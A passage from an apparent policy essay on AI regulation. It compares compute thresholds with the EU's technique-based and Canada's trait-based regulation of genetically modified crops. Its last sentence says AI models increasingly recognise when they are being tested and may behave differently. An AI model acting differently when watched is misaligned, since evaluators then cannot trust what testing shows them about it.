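These failures need different fixes. A government can deal with faster chips by changing the threshold, but that did not help once buyers could link many ordinary machines into a powerful cluster, because the measure rated one machine at a time. A count of training compute has the same limitation with model C, whose abilities came largely from another company's training run. Resetting the threshold with capability tests would deal with better algorithms, but to deal with distillation, a regulator would need the power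 to change what it counts.

Genetically modified crops offer a direct comparison between method and capability. The European Union regulates them mainly by technique. Its 2001 directive covers organisms with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally, but exempts some methods of causing mutations (mutagenesis). For decades breeders had used radiation or chemicals to cause many random mutations and then kept the useful plants. Gene editing, which came later, can make one small change at a chosen place.

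In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms produced by mutagenesis are genetically modified organisms, and that only methods with a long record of safe use are exempt from the rules on them. The full rules therefore applied to a plant with a single edited gene but not to one with thousands of random mutations. The ruling was also difficult to enforce, because a small edit can be identical to a natural mutation. A laboratory can find such a change but not prove which technique produced it. An inspector with only model C's weights would have a similar problem.

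Canada requires approval for any plant with a trait that is new to the country's cultivated plants and could affect the environment, whatever method the breeder used. Canola made resistant to a herbicide through chemical mutagenesis needed approval in Canada but was exempt in Europe. Developers can't avoid the Canadian rule by relabeling their technique, but deciding whether a trait is new takes judgment, and the developer initially decides whether its plant needs approval.

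The EU has since moved toward a mixture. In December 2025, negotiators for its Parliament and member states agreed on a reform for plants made with newer genomic techniques. Plants with limited changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the rules for genetically modified organisms. Those rules would still apply to plants with larger changes and to plants with any edit for herbicide tolerance. The reform would therefore cover plants based on the technique used, but how strictly the EU regulated them would depend on the extent of the change and the trait.

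Canada's approach would be harder to apply to AI. A breeder can grow a new plant in a confined field and examine its traits before anyone sells the seed, whereas a developer can put an agent to work inside the company as soon as training ends. AI models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which isn't a concern with canola.
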